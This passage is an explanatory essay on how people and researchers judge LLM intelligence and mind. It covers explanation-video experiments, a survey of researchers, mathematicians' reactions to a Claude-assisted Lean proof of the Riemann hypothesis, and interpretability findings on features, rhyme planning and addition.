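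One video presented LLMs as machines. It explained next-word prediction with examples, such as that an LLM might predict "beach" or "mountains" after "My favorite summer activity is going to the". Another video presented LLMs as tools and gave advice on using them. The third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. All the participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities.

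The companion video raised the ratings, to an average of 2.76 among its viewers compared with 2.40 among everyone else. The increase was about half a point both for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering (5.00 against 4.47) and for capacities the researchers called emotional, which included having intentions and being self-aware (2.15 against 1.62). The video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers left those five out, so viewers had evidently drawn further conclusions from what they heard. Some may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

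The machine video had no detectable effect on these ratings, but it did change other attitudes. Its viewers felt more positive about LLMs than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). These results count against the idea that explaining an LLM makes it seem less impressive, because viewers should then have liked LLMs less or thought them less capable of reasoning.

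A failure to detect an effect doesn't prove that there is none. People already rated LLMs so low on emotional capacities that an explanation could hardly lower the ratings further, though the cognitive ratings had plenty of room to fall. The three videos also overlapped, because all of them included a section on how LLMs learn from data. And the machine video explained attention, one part of an LLM, by having viewers notice which words they had relied on to guess "beach". The narration then said that attention in LLMs "works similarly", which may have made the video less likely to persuade viewers that a machine has no mind.

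The machine video also didn't show viewers why an LLM had produced a particular reply, as ELIZA's script could, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a real account of a learned mechanism. It does suggest that hearing "it predicts the next word" is not enough to change people's minds. Critics who call LLMs "just autocomplete" may be expressing a doubt they already had for other reasons.

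Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings of LLMs' mental capacities (4.95 against 4.47), although the average rating barely differed. In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak found that people who merely believed they could get an explanation of an algorithm felt they understood it better, without reading the explanation.

### What people do with the explanation

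Allison Chen's team repeated the experiment with 604 new participants in August 2025, using ten of the 40 capacities, and again only the companion video raised the ratings. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional LLM called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers so that half were wrong and half contradicted themselves. One answer said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned.

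Participants agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. They agreed with 85% of its consistent answers and 62% of its contradictory ones. People who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57% of the contradictory answers. The mechanical explanation seems to have made them more alert to contradictions, even though it did not change what kind of thing they took an LLM to be.

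This benefit may not carry over to other systems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) describes experiments with much simpler prediction models, in which some participants could see how the model worked. These participants were better at anticipating the model's predictions but no more inclined to follow them. They were also worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

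Theta's poor answers may have affected beliefs about LLMs more than the explanation did. Among people who saw the companion video, those who rated LLMs' cognitive capacities before working with Theta gave them 5.83, while those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. Among people who saw the tool video, the ratings were 5.33 before and 4.79 after. This evidence is weak because the difference was not reliable when the researchers combined all four groups.

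Average ratings of LLMs' cognitive capacities also fell between the two experiments, from 5.58 to 5.22, while the models were improving. The AI effect would lead one to expect this. But two samples taken nine months apart can't show a trend, and Allison Chen and colleagues suggest only that people may have become more familiar with the technology.

### Explanations that sound like thinking

Users can often read a chatbot's own account of how it reached an answer. Many LLMs write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they give a final answer, and chatbots often show users these steps or a summary of them. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that these accounts lead people to credit LLMs with understanding.

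They present an argument, not an experiment. A typical chain of thought includes phrases about making an assumption and then reconsidering it, which sound like a person deliberating. They think these phrases encourage readers to see the LLM as having a mind, and so as able to make judgements on their behalf. But they don't think this is enough to make people defer to it. People believe that others have minds, but they wouldn't let just anyone calculate a dose of medicine. In their view, people defer to an LLM when they also believe it knows more than they do.

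The steps that a user reads may also differ from the process that produced the answer. If so, the user feels that they understand the answer but lacks an accurate explanation of it. Lack and colleagues describe an earlier study of clinicians who received AI advice with explanations attached. When an explanation conflicted with established medical facts, some clinicians concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

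Lack and colleagues assume that LLMs reproduce patterns in language without understanding meaning, so they regard any belief that an LLM understands as a mistake. That assumption is disputed, but their claim about psychology doesn't depend on it. Researchers could test the claim by giving two groups the same answers, one with the intermediate steps and one without, and asking both about the LLM's mental capacities. The companion video provides some indirect support, since it shows that describing an LLM in mental terms can lead people to attribute more of a mind to it. If visible reasoning has the same effect, an explanation can make a machine seem more like a mind, which is the opposite of what happened to Weizenbaum's readers.

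### Cars that won't start

The idea that people see minds in what they don't understand is much older than computers. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) quotes David Hume, who wrote in 1757 that people who don't know the causes of events attribute thought, reason and passion to them. Waytz and colleagues proposed that people treat an object as if it had a mind in order to make sense of it. People want to understand, predict and control their surroundings, and they know more about human minds than about most other things.

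In one earlier study, people rated an unpredictable dog as more humanlike than a predictable one, but the dogs might have differed in other ways too. Waytz and colleagues therefore ran five studies in which they either made a nonhuman thing seem less predictable or gave people a greater incentive to master it. Both changes led people to attribute more of a mind to it. In a sixth study, thinking of something in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand.

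In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, the psychologist Nicholas Epley gives the example of a driver who goes about the day if the car starts, but "gives it a mind" and gets angry with it if it won't.

This is the best experimental support for the prediction that people are more likely to attribute a mind to a system they don't understand, but the example also shows its limits. The driver knows no more about engines on mornings when the car starts. The difference on mornings when it doesn't is that the car has done something unexpected when the driver needs it. Not knowing the mechanism is therefore not enough to make people see a mind, and an LLM that reliably does what its users expect may not puzzle them, however opaque it is to its developers.

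Waytz and colleagues add that people who already have a more suitable concept for a thing may use that to make sense of it. For the 45% who think that chatbots look up their answers, that concept is a database. It could fail to explain why a chatbot invents a book or writes an angry reply, because databases don't normally do either, and users may then begin to wonder whether the chatbot has a mind.

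People may also look for different parts of a mind in a thing depending on what they want from it. In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) tested whether people who want to predict and control something focus on its agency, or capacity to plan and act, while people who want company focus on its feelings. Such an effect would fit the results from Allison Chen's participants, who rated LLMs high on cognitive capacities (4.60 on average) and low on emotional ones (1.75). A simpler explanation is that people see LLMs solve problems but don't see them suffer.

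### Magic without capability

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested participants' knowledge of AI with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions and compared the scores with their attitudes to AI. They generally found that people who knew more about AI wanted to use it less. Most people expect the opposite, including all 36 executives they surveyed at a large European insurance company.

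In one of their seven studies, 1,000 participants also rated how magical AI seemed, how much awe it inspired, how capable it was and how much they feared its effects on humanity. To measure how magical AI seemed, the researchers used statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". They reported their results as test statistics, which convert to correlations by the standard formula

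r = t / √(t² + df)

where t is the test statistic and df, the degrees of freedom, is 998:

| Attitude to AI | Correlation with AI knowledge |
| --- | --- |
| It seems magical | −0.21 |
| It inspires awe | −0.21 |
| Fear of its effects on humanity | −0.11 |
| Readiness to adopt AI products | −0.07 |
| Belief that it is capable | +0.15 |

People who knew less about AI found it more magical and awe-inspiring, but also less capable. They were slightly keener to adopt it, even though they feared it more. These correlations are modest. Knowledge accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how magical people found AI. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population, the correlation between knowing about AI and finding it magical was stronger, at about −0.34.

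Campolo and Crawford described enchantment as a combination of mystery and superhuman accuracy. But members of the public can evidently find AI mysterious, and marvel at what it does, without thinking it does it well.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human qualities that some tasks seem to require. If an AI system predicts how funny a joke is, a person who knows little about AI may suppose that it has a sense of humour, and find that magical. Someone who knows more may realise that the system can find patterns in jokes without one. To test this explanation, they asked another 1,006 people about pairs of related tasks, such as writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts and sources in journalism. People who knew less about AI were more willing to have it do tasks that seem to need distinctively human qualities, like writing the editorial, while people who knew more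 were more willing to have it do tasks that don't, like fact-checking.

That reversal is good evidence for their explanation. However, across the seven studies they measured magic, awe and willingness to use AI, but not whether people believed that AI had a sense of humour or any other mental quality. The results therefore support the prediction about mind attribution only indirectly.

These studies also can't show that learning about AI makes it seem less magical, because they didn't teach participants about AI. People who scored well on AI knowledge also tended to score well on general knowledge (a correlation of 0.51), and they may differ from low scorers in other ways. Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI could reduce its appeal, but when Allison Chen's team explained LLMs to people, those people liked LLMs more. Five minutes of explanation may be too little to make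 AI seem less magical, or people who learn a lot about AI may have been less easily awed to begin with.

### The feeling of understanding a judge

People also compare machines with other people, whose workings they don't know either. Vannacci argued that the person, not the LLM, is the black box, but most of the public seem to feel the opposite.

In *The Human Black-Box* (2022), Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner studied how well people think they understand decisions made by humans and by algorithms. They asked about 400 people how well they understood the way a judge, or an algorithm, estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Others had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding, and their averages were only 3.22 for the judge and 3.03 for the algorithm. Most of the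 apparent difference in understanding was therefore an illusion. The researchers found the same pattern for recruiters who assess video interviews and for radiologists who examine scans.

They suspected that people understand a judge by imagining what they would do in the judge's place. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to estimate the risk of reoffending, and told others that ordinary people find it very difficult. Those who were told it is easy felt they understood judges better, but hardly felt they understood an algorithm any better. People's confidence in how they would make the decision themselves also correlated more closely with their claimed understanding of the judge (0.76) than of the algorithm (0.48).

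Bonezzi and colleagues measured people's sense of understanding, not their beliefs about intelligence, but their results suggest how ignorance could lead people to say that AI is missing something. People who don't know how a judge reaches a decision can draw on their own experience of making decisions. They have no such experience to draw on when they think about an algorithm, and may conclude that there is nothing there. Like the idea that people believe in hidden essences, this is a conjecture about AI that needs its own test. Researchers could ask people whether they think a system lacks something, and then see whether explaining the system, or pointing out how little they know about judges, changes their answer.

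People's false sense that they understand each other also affects what they are willing to use. *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, by Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, reports five experiments with 2,699 participants, in which people resisted medical AI partly because it felt like a black box and partly because they overestimated how well they understood human doctors. This is compatible with Tully and colleagues' finding that people who know less are generally more willing to use AI, because Tully and colleagues tested what people knew, while Cadario and colleagues studied how well people *felt* they understood a decision. Someone who is sure that chatbots use a database would do badly on the test but feel no lack of understanding.

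### Awe, trust, capability and mind

The evidence bears on the two predictions about mind attribution as follows:

| Study | Which prediction it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Allison Chen and colleagues | Not the prediction that explaining LLMs lowers mind attribution, since a mechanical explanation had no detectable effect |
| Waytz and colleagues | That not understanding something raises mind attribution, provided that it is also unpredictable |
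| Tully and colleagues | Both predictions, but only indirectly, through magic and awe |
| Bonezzi and colleagues | Neither, though people do feel that they understand algorithms less well than humans |

People's awe of AI, their trust in it, and their beliefs about whether it is capable or has a mind often vary separately. People who know little about AI feel more awe of it than people who know more, but think it less capable. In Allison Chen's first experiment, viewers of the companion video attributed the most mental capacities to LLMs, yet they trusted LLMs' outputs less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77). Polls showing rising trust in chatbots are therefore poor evidence that more people think chatbots have minds.

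People's beliefs about whether software is intelligent, trustworthy and able to understand and plan sometimes move together. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people translations next to the original texts. Some translations were easy to read but left things out, and others kept more of the original. With simple stories, people rated the more faithful translations higher. They also rated the software behind them as more intelligent, more trustworthy and more like an agent that understands and plans, although nobody had told them how it worked. With difficult literary and philosophical prose, people did not reliably rate the software behind the more faithful translations higher on any of these measures, even though they could check the original on the screen.

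## How researchers judge intelligence, and the proofs they cannot read

Much of the public is mistaken about how developers build chatbots. Researchers in AI and neighbouring fields mostly know how the models are trained but, like the public, can't read the mechanism the models learn. Researchers' opinions are therefore better evidence than the public's of what people conclude when the mechanism is the main thing they don't know.

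*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, in fields including natural language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience. 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent.

### What the researchers thought LLMs lacked

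Respondents ticked the criteria that mattered for their own use of the word "intelligence". They then ticked, on the same list, the ones that current systems lacked:

| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
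| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

A majority thought LLMs lacked each of the three most popular criteria. Since 83% called reasoning important and 59% said LLMs lacked it, at least 42% must have said both. Only 35% counted consciousness as part of intelligence, so doubts about whether LLMs are conscious can't explain most of the scepticism.

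The survey also asked which of several animals and machines were intelligent. More respondents chose ants than LLM chatbots, and more chose chatbots than amoebas. In Nature, Chen and colleagues define general intelligence roughly by how many human cognitive tasks a system can do, which would rank chatbots above ants. Perhaps respondents credited ants with coping with a changing environment.

Respondents were a little more positive about future systems. When Højer and colleagues asked whether later systems based on similar technology would meet their criteria, 40% agreed and 16% strongly disagreed, compared with 31% who strongly disagreed about current systems. For its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked a narrower question, whether scaling up current approaches would lead to AGI. About three quarters of respondents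 thought it unlikely or very unlikely. That question is about how far current approaches can go, so someone could give this answer and still think that present models are already quite intelligent.

Senior researchers were the least likely to call LLMs intelligent, at about 23%, compared with 48% of postdocs and 56% of students. Computational linguists were among the most sceptical by field, with about 14% calling LLMs intelligent.

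Researchers' opinions were also correlated with their research goals. The 16.2% who aimed to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to think LLMs are intelligent, and those who study or criticise technology's place in society were more likely to strongly disagree that they are. Both associations are modest (0.21 and 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1), and neither shows whether the goal or the opinion came first. Wanting to build an intelligent machine may make researchers more willing to call LLMs intelligent, or researchers who already think machines can be intelligent may be more likely to try to build them.

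These percentages don't describe researchers in general, because Højer and colleagues advertised the survey on social media and academic mailing lists, and anyone could answer. The respondents included 240 people in academia and only 59 in industry, and most were in north-western Europe or North America. Another 86 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and many of them stopped just before the questions about intelligence.

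The answers also date from December 2024, so a researcher who said that LLMs lacked reasoning was judging much weaker systems than those of 2026. Opinion had already shifted by then. In a 2022 survey, language researchers split evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, whereas only 36% of Højer and colleagues' respondents said that LLMs lacked language understanding. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests the opposite of the AI effect, in which people withdraw credit as models improve.

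### What the survey can show about opacity

The survey shows that most of these researchers would not call LLMs intelligent, but it didn't cover their reasons. A respondent might tick "lacks reasoning" after watching models fail at puzzles, or because nobody has found reasoning inside a model and the respondent won't assume it is there.

A follow-up survey could tell these people apart by describing one of two imaginary models. The first no longer makes the mistakes, but its mechanism is still unreadable. The second still makes them, but interpretability researchers have found that it works through problems by a general method and slips while carrying it out. Someone who judges by failures should credit only the first with reasoning, while someone who wants to see the mechanism should credit only the second. Anyone who rejects both must have another objection, such as the lack of a body.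 Questioning the same 303 people again would also help, since those who judged by failures should have changed their minds about at least some kinds of reasoning.

The existing answers contain a few hints. Nobody fully understands ants' brains, so respondents who called ants intelligent can't have thought that an unreadable mechanism rules out intelligence. They might still count opacity against a machine, as Maudlin would, because ants evolved and engineers built the LLM. Also, 62% said no adequate test of intelligence exists. A high score would not convince them that a system is intelligent, though an obvious failure might still convince them that it isn't.

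The question about future systems is less informative because it didn't specify how well those systems would perform. Respondents who answered no may have expected more failures, or may have decided in advance that no success would count.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 mathematicians had to judge a machine's success at a problem that many of them considered the greatest in their subject, although they could not understand how the machine worked or read its answer.

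The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard smooth estimate, called the logarithmic integral, is too high by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the error at x does not grow much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the points where a function called zeta equals zero. He supposed that all of these points, except the negative even numbers, lie on the line where the real part is 1/2.

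Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it. They worked on the proof from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), and Alpöge released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument.

Alpöge chose the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a long chain of mathematical transformations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out that the chain had to have length √X for a sum over numbers up to X. In his announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that this line alone would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there had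 been tens of such moments. In a footnote, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of both communities ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a wrong argument.

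Most of the 17 million lines turned out to be unnecessary. Alpöge wrote that the code "is full of garbage". On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published a version of about 300,000 lines, written to be readable, and a compact one of about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports this and adds that Alpöge was joking when he mentioned a written version more than 250,000 pages long, a figure many newspapers repeated as fact.

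### An opaque system and an opaque product

People who say that "nobody understands" the Riemann proof can mean that Claude is an opaque system, because nobody knows the learned mechanism by which Claude found the argument. They can also mean that the 17 million lines were an opaque product, because nobody could follow the argument itself.

A system that is not opaque can still produce an opaque result. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive calculations by conventional computer programs. According to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express, the journal's referees spent years on the proof and still could not certify all of it.

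An AI system's opaque output can also become clear while the system itself remains opaque. In the summer of 2026, an earlier attempt by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis failed but produced a large advance on a related problem. Youness Lamzouri, a mathematician at the University of Lorraine, then confirmed the advance in a more intuitive way and extended it, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*. He made the mathematics easier to understand without learning anything about Claude's parameters. Conversely, interpretability researchers could discover how Claude searches for proofs without explaining why the primes behave as they do.

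Mathematicians could trust a proof from a machine they don't understand because they understand the program that checked it. Lean's central part, its kernel, is small and applies fixed logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have also written versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another. An argument that passes is valid regardless of who or what wrote it. Doctors have no such checker for a diagnosis, so they have to rely much more on the track record of the system that produced it.

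### True, understood, intelligent

Mathematicians' reactions to the proof mix three judgements: whether the theorem is true, whether anyone understands why, and whether the prover is intelligent.

There was little argument about whether the result was true. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said he was 98 or 99% confident before the official checks were finished. He added that one has to be careful that a Lean proof establishes "the thing that you want it to be proving", in remarks that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. Two independent tools have since confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the Lean library's own statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Other researchers can now build on the theorem without following its proof, and *Sharp tails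 for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026) already cites the Lean files.

The complaints were mostly about understanding. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is really about the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Hindustan Times reported that Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem, but also found it "slightly unsatisfying". "We really wanted to know why it was true," he said. Hardly anyone had doubted the hypothesis, so mathematicians had hoped for an explanation more than for certainty.

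The position of Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, is harder to classify. A column in The New Indian Express quotes him as saying "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" and comparing the result to strip-mining a landscape. The column presents this as his response to the Riemann proof but doesn't say where he made the remark. It also says he appreciated the progress. The Algorithmic Bridge reports a milder response, that the proof will take time to digest but there is at least a human author to consult.

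Mathematicians are coming to understand the proof piece by piece. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the basic argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. Mathematicians in Zagreb have used their own AI tools to turn the entire proof into an ordinary article, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page note, "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans". According to MeteoWeb's summary, Holtz takes a weighted sum over primes, sampled only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). She proves that if zeta had even one zero off the line, the sampled sums would sometimes exceed a certain limit on their growth. They never do, so no such zero exists. But readers still depend on the Lean code for the hard part, which is the proof that the sums stay within the limit.

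A reader of Holtz's note therefore understands why the hypothesis follows from the limit, but not why the limit holds. Readers can understand a proof to different degrees, even though checking it only shows whether it is correct, and Radziwiłł's "at all" may soon stop being true. Some of the ideas also look reusable, which counts against the strip-mining comparison. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions, though its version assumes three outside results.

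These remarks by Radziwiłł, Maynard and Tao leave open whether Claude is intelligent, because a proof that explains nothing to its readers could still have taken great intelligence to find. None of the three denied there that Claude is intelligent, or mentioned that its own workings are opaque.

Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, came closer to the question when he defended Alpöge against the charge that he should not have released a proof he didn't understand. Calegari borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. Alpöge, he suggested, had found the volume with the proof in it and taken it down, without claiming to have written it in the traditional way. This might make the discovery sound like clerical work, but the size of the library matters. Suppose that a line of the compact version has 40 characters and that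 each character is one of 100 symbols. The proof is then about 3 million characters long, and the number of possible books of that length is

100³'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

Nobody finds a particular book in such a library by browsing. Claude also couldn't look the proof up, as Block's machine looks up its replies, because nobody had written it. Whatever Claude's mechanism is, it must be very good at ruling out large parts of the library without searching them.

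It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the partnership to a skilful jockey on a really fast horse, and Alpöge had steered the work to the right part of the problem. Claude's later work is useful evidence, because it cut a proof to a two-hundredth of its length while keeping it valid. Even with mathematicians helping, that is a demanding version of the follow-up questions that Turing's examiner asked.

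The proof is weaker evidence of *general* intelligence. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind it doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Reading the proof wouldn't answer that objection, because it depends on what else the model can do.

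### Is "this is not maths" the AI effect?

The mathematician Eugenia Cheng went further than Radziwiłł, writing in The Observer that she didn't think the AI-generated "proof" was maths. She compared it to inventing a helicopter that could fly to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement in helicopter technology but "nothing to do with mountaineering" (quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

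After a machine helped to solve the problem, some mathematicians replied that solving problems was never the point. This looks like the AI effect. Mathematicians have long won prizes for solving famous problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute was offering $1 million for this one. Before that, in March 2026, Tao had said that people value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution seemed to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas.

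Several of them had said so before 20 November, but only after LLMs had given them a reason to by solving major open problems. In a lecture on 9 October, Tao called problem-solving only a means to broader ends, and said that "further blind optimization" of it alone was now harming mathematics. A month earlier, Tao (2026) had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, in which 25 Fields medallists declared that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are severely misaligned. The declaration acknowledges that LLMs were already solving major open problems by then.

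William Thurston's essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" is much better evidence that the view is sincere, because he published it in 1994. Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly". He discussed the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. He thought the controversy over that proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness, and arose because people also wanted to understand it. Nobody was arguing about whether Appel and Haken's program was intelligent, so the people who wanted to understand the proof can't have been trying to protect human intelligence from it.

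Thurston had also seen this happen with his own proofs. In the 1970s he proved a string of theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians began to leave the subject, and advised students to avoid it, because they thought he was using up its open problems. He concluded that he had been supplying theorems when his colleagues wanted understanding. This is very close to the strip-mining complaint, but nobody thought Thurston lacked intelligence.

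When Radziwiłł objects that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true, he is applying a standard that mathematicians have long applied to programs and to each other. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one doesn't fully understand, but he was criticising Alpöge and not Claude. Mathematicians may sincerely want proofs to explain and still be giving that standard more weight now that it is convenient, with machines beating them at solving problems. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), an essay about how AI could destroy the field, opens with another of Thurston's lines, that theorems by themselves are not the product of mathematics.

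Cheng's helicopter comparison differs from Thurston's measure, by which an obscure proof is still mathematics, though poor or unfinished. A helicopter also leaves no route up the mountain that others can follow. The 17 million lines were much the same when Alpöge released them, but Rubinstein has since marked out a route in 15 steps. And even if flying to the summit isn't mountaineering, the helicopter may still fly well. To argue that the proof isn't mathematics, and therefore took no intelligence to find, would be an example of the AI effect.

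The two explanations of the "not maths" reaction lead to different predictions about the coming months. Critics who care about understanding should view the proof more favourably as readable accounts of it improve, even if machines help to write them. Holtz wrote her six pages with help from ChatGPT. They are still mathematics by Thurston's measure, because their readers understand more than they did before. A critic who rejected them because ChatGPT helped write them would need a different standard.

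## What has been found inside the models, and whether it settles anything

Researchers have traced how older and smaller models do simple things, such as adding two numbers or finding a rhyme, but nobody has traced how Claude found its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This research matters most to people who judge intelligence by how a system reaches its answers. Some philosophers think that judgements about whether LLMs understand anything should wait for more of this research. Some researchers doubt that anyone will ever be able to read a large network well enough for that.

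### Waiting for the mechanism

In Part I of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call it the Redescription Fallacy to argue that an LLM can't have some ability because it only does statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Vannacci's argument comes close to this fallacy, and the same reply applies, because a model that predicts tokens could also really be multiplying.

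Part II (2024) adds that inspecting a model's objective, architecture or parameters won't reveal its abilities either. The argument is about what causes a model's behaviour, which researchers find out by changing one part of the model and observing the effect. This should also make enthusiasts more cautious, since a shallow mechanism can produce good answers.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, suggest what to look for. They start from the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds:

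- Conceptual understanding, in which a model has one internal representation for something that people describe in many different ways.
- Understanding of the state of the world, in which a model connects these representations to form facts and keeps track of changes.
- Principled understanding, in which a model replaces many memorised cases with a compact procedure that covers them all.

Each kind corresponds to something researchers could find, or fail to find, inside a model.

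### How researchers read a model

Most artificial neurons in an LLM respond to several unrelated things, so researchers usually can't find a concept by looking at a single neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer of the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own pattern of activity across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. To find features, they often train a second network to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. They then label each feature based on which texts make it active.

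In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when a text in any of several languages mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, or when the model was given a picture of it. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the feature could have represented bridges or famous landmarks in general. The researchers therefore checked that its strongest activations all came from the Golden Gate Bridge. They also set the feature to ten times its normal maximum activation. When the model was then asked about its physical form, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

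To explain an answer, researchers also have to find out how features affect each other. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million features replaced part of the original machinery. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened others, leaving out features that made little difference. The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. They tested it by changing the same features in the original.

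For example, Claude correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step method.

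### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, although the researchers had expected Claude to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit".

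They repeated this with a random sample of 25 poems, activating a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, which may mean that Claude didn't always plan or that their tools missed some of its plans.

In 2024, LeCun named planning as one of four things LLMs lacked. Choosing a rhyme a few words ahead is planning on a very small scale, and it doesn't show that the model could plan a journey. But it does refute the idea that a system that produces one word at a time can't prepare for a later one.

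### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how Claude adds two-digit numbers. They recorded how its features responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and then traced 36 + 59. One set of features estimated the size of the answer, leading to a feature for sums near 92. In another set, which worked out the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two sets produced the answer, 95.

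In a simplified version of this method, the answer is whichever number has the right last digit and is closest to the estimate. The numbers ending in 5 around 92 are 85, 95 and 105, at distances of 7, 3 and 13, so the answer is 95. If e is the estimate and a and b are the numbers to be added, the method is certain to work whenever

|e − (a + b)| < 5

An estimate of 89 would be 6 too low, and the method would give 85.

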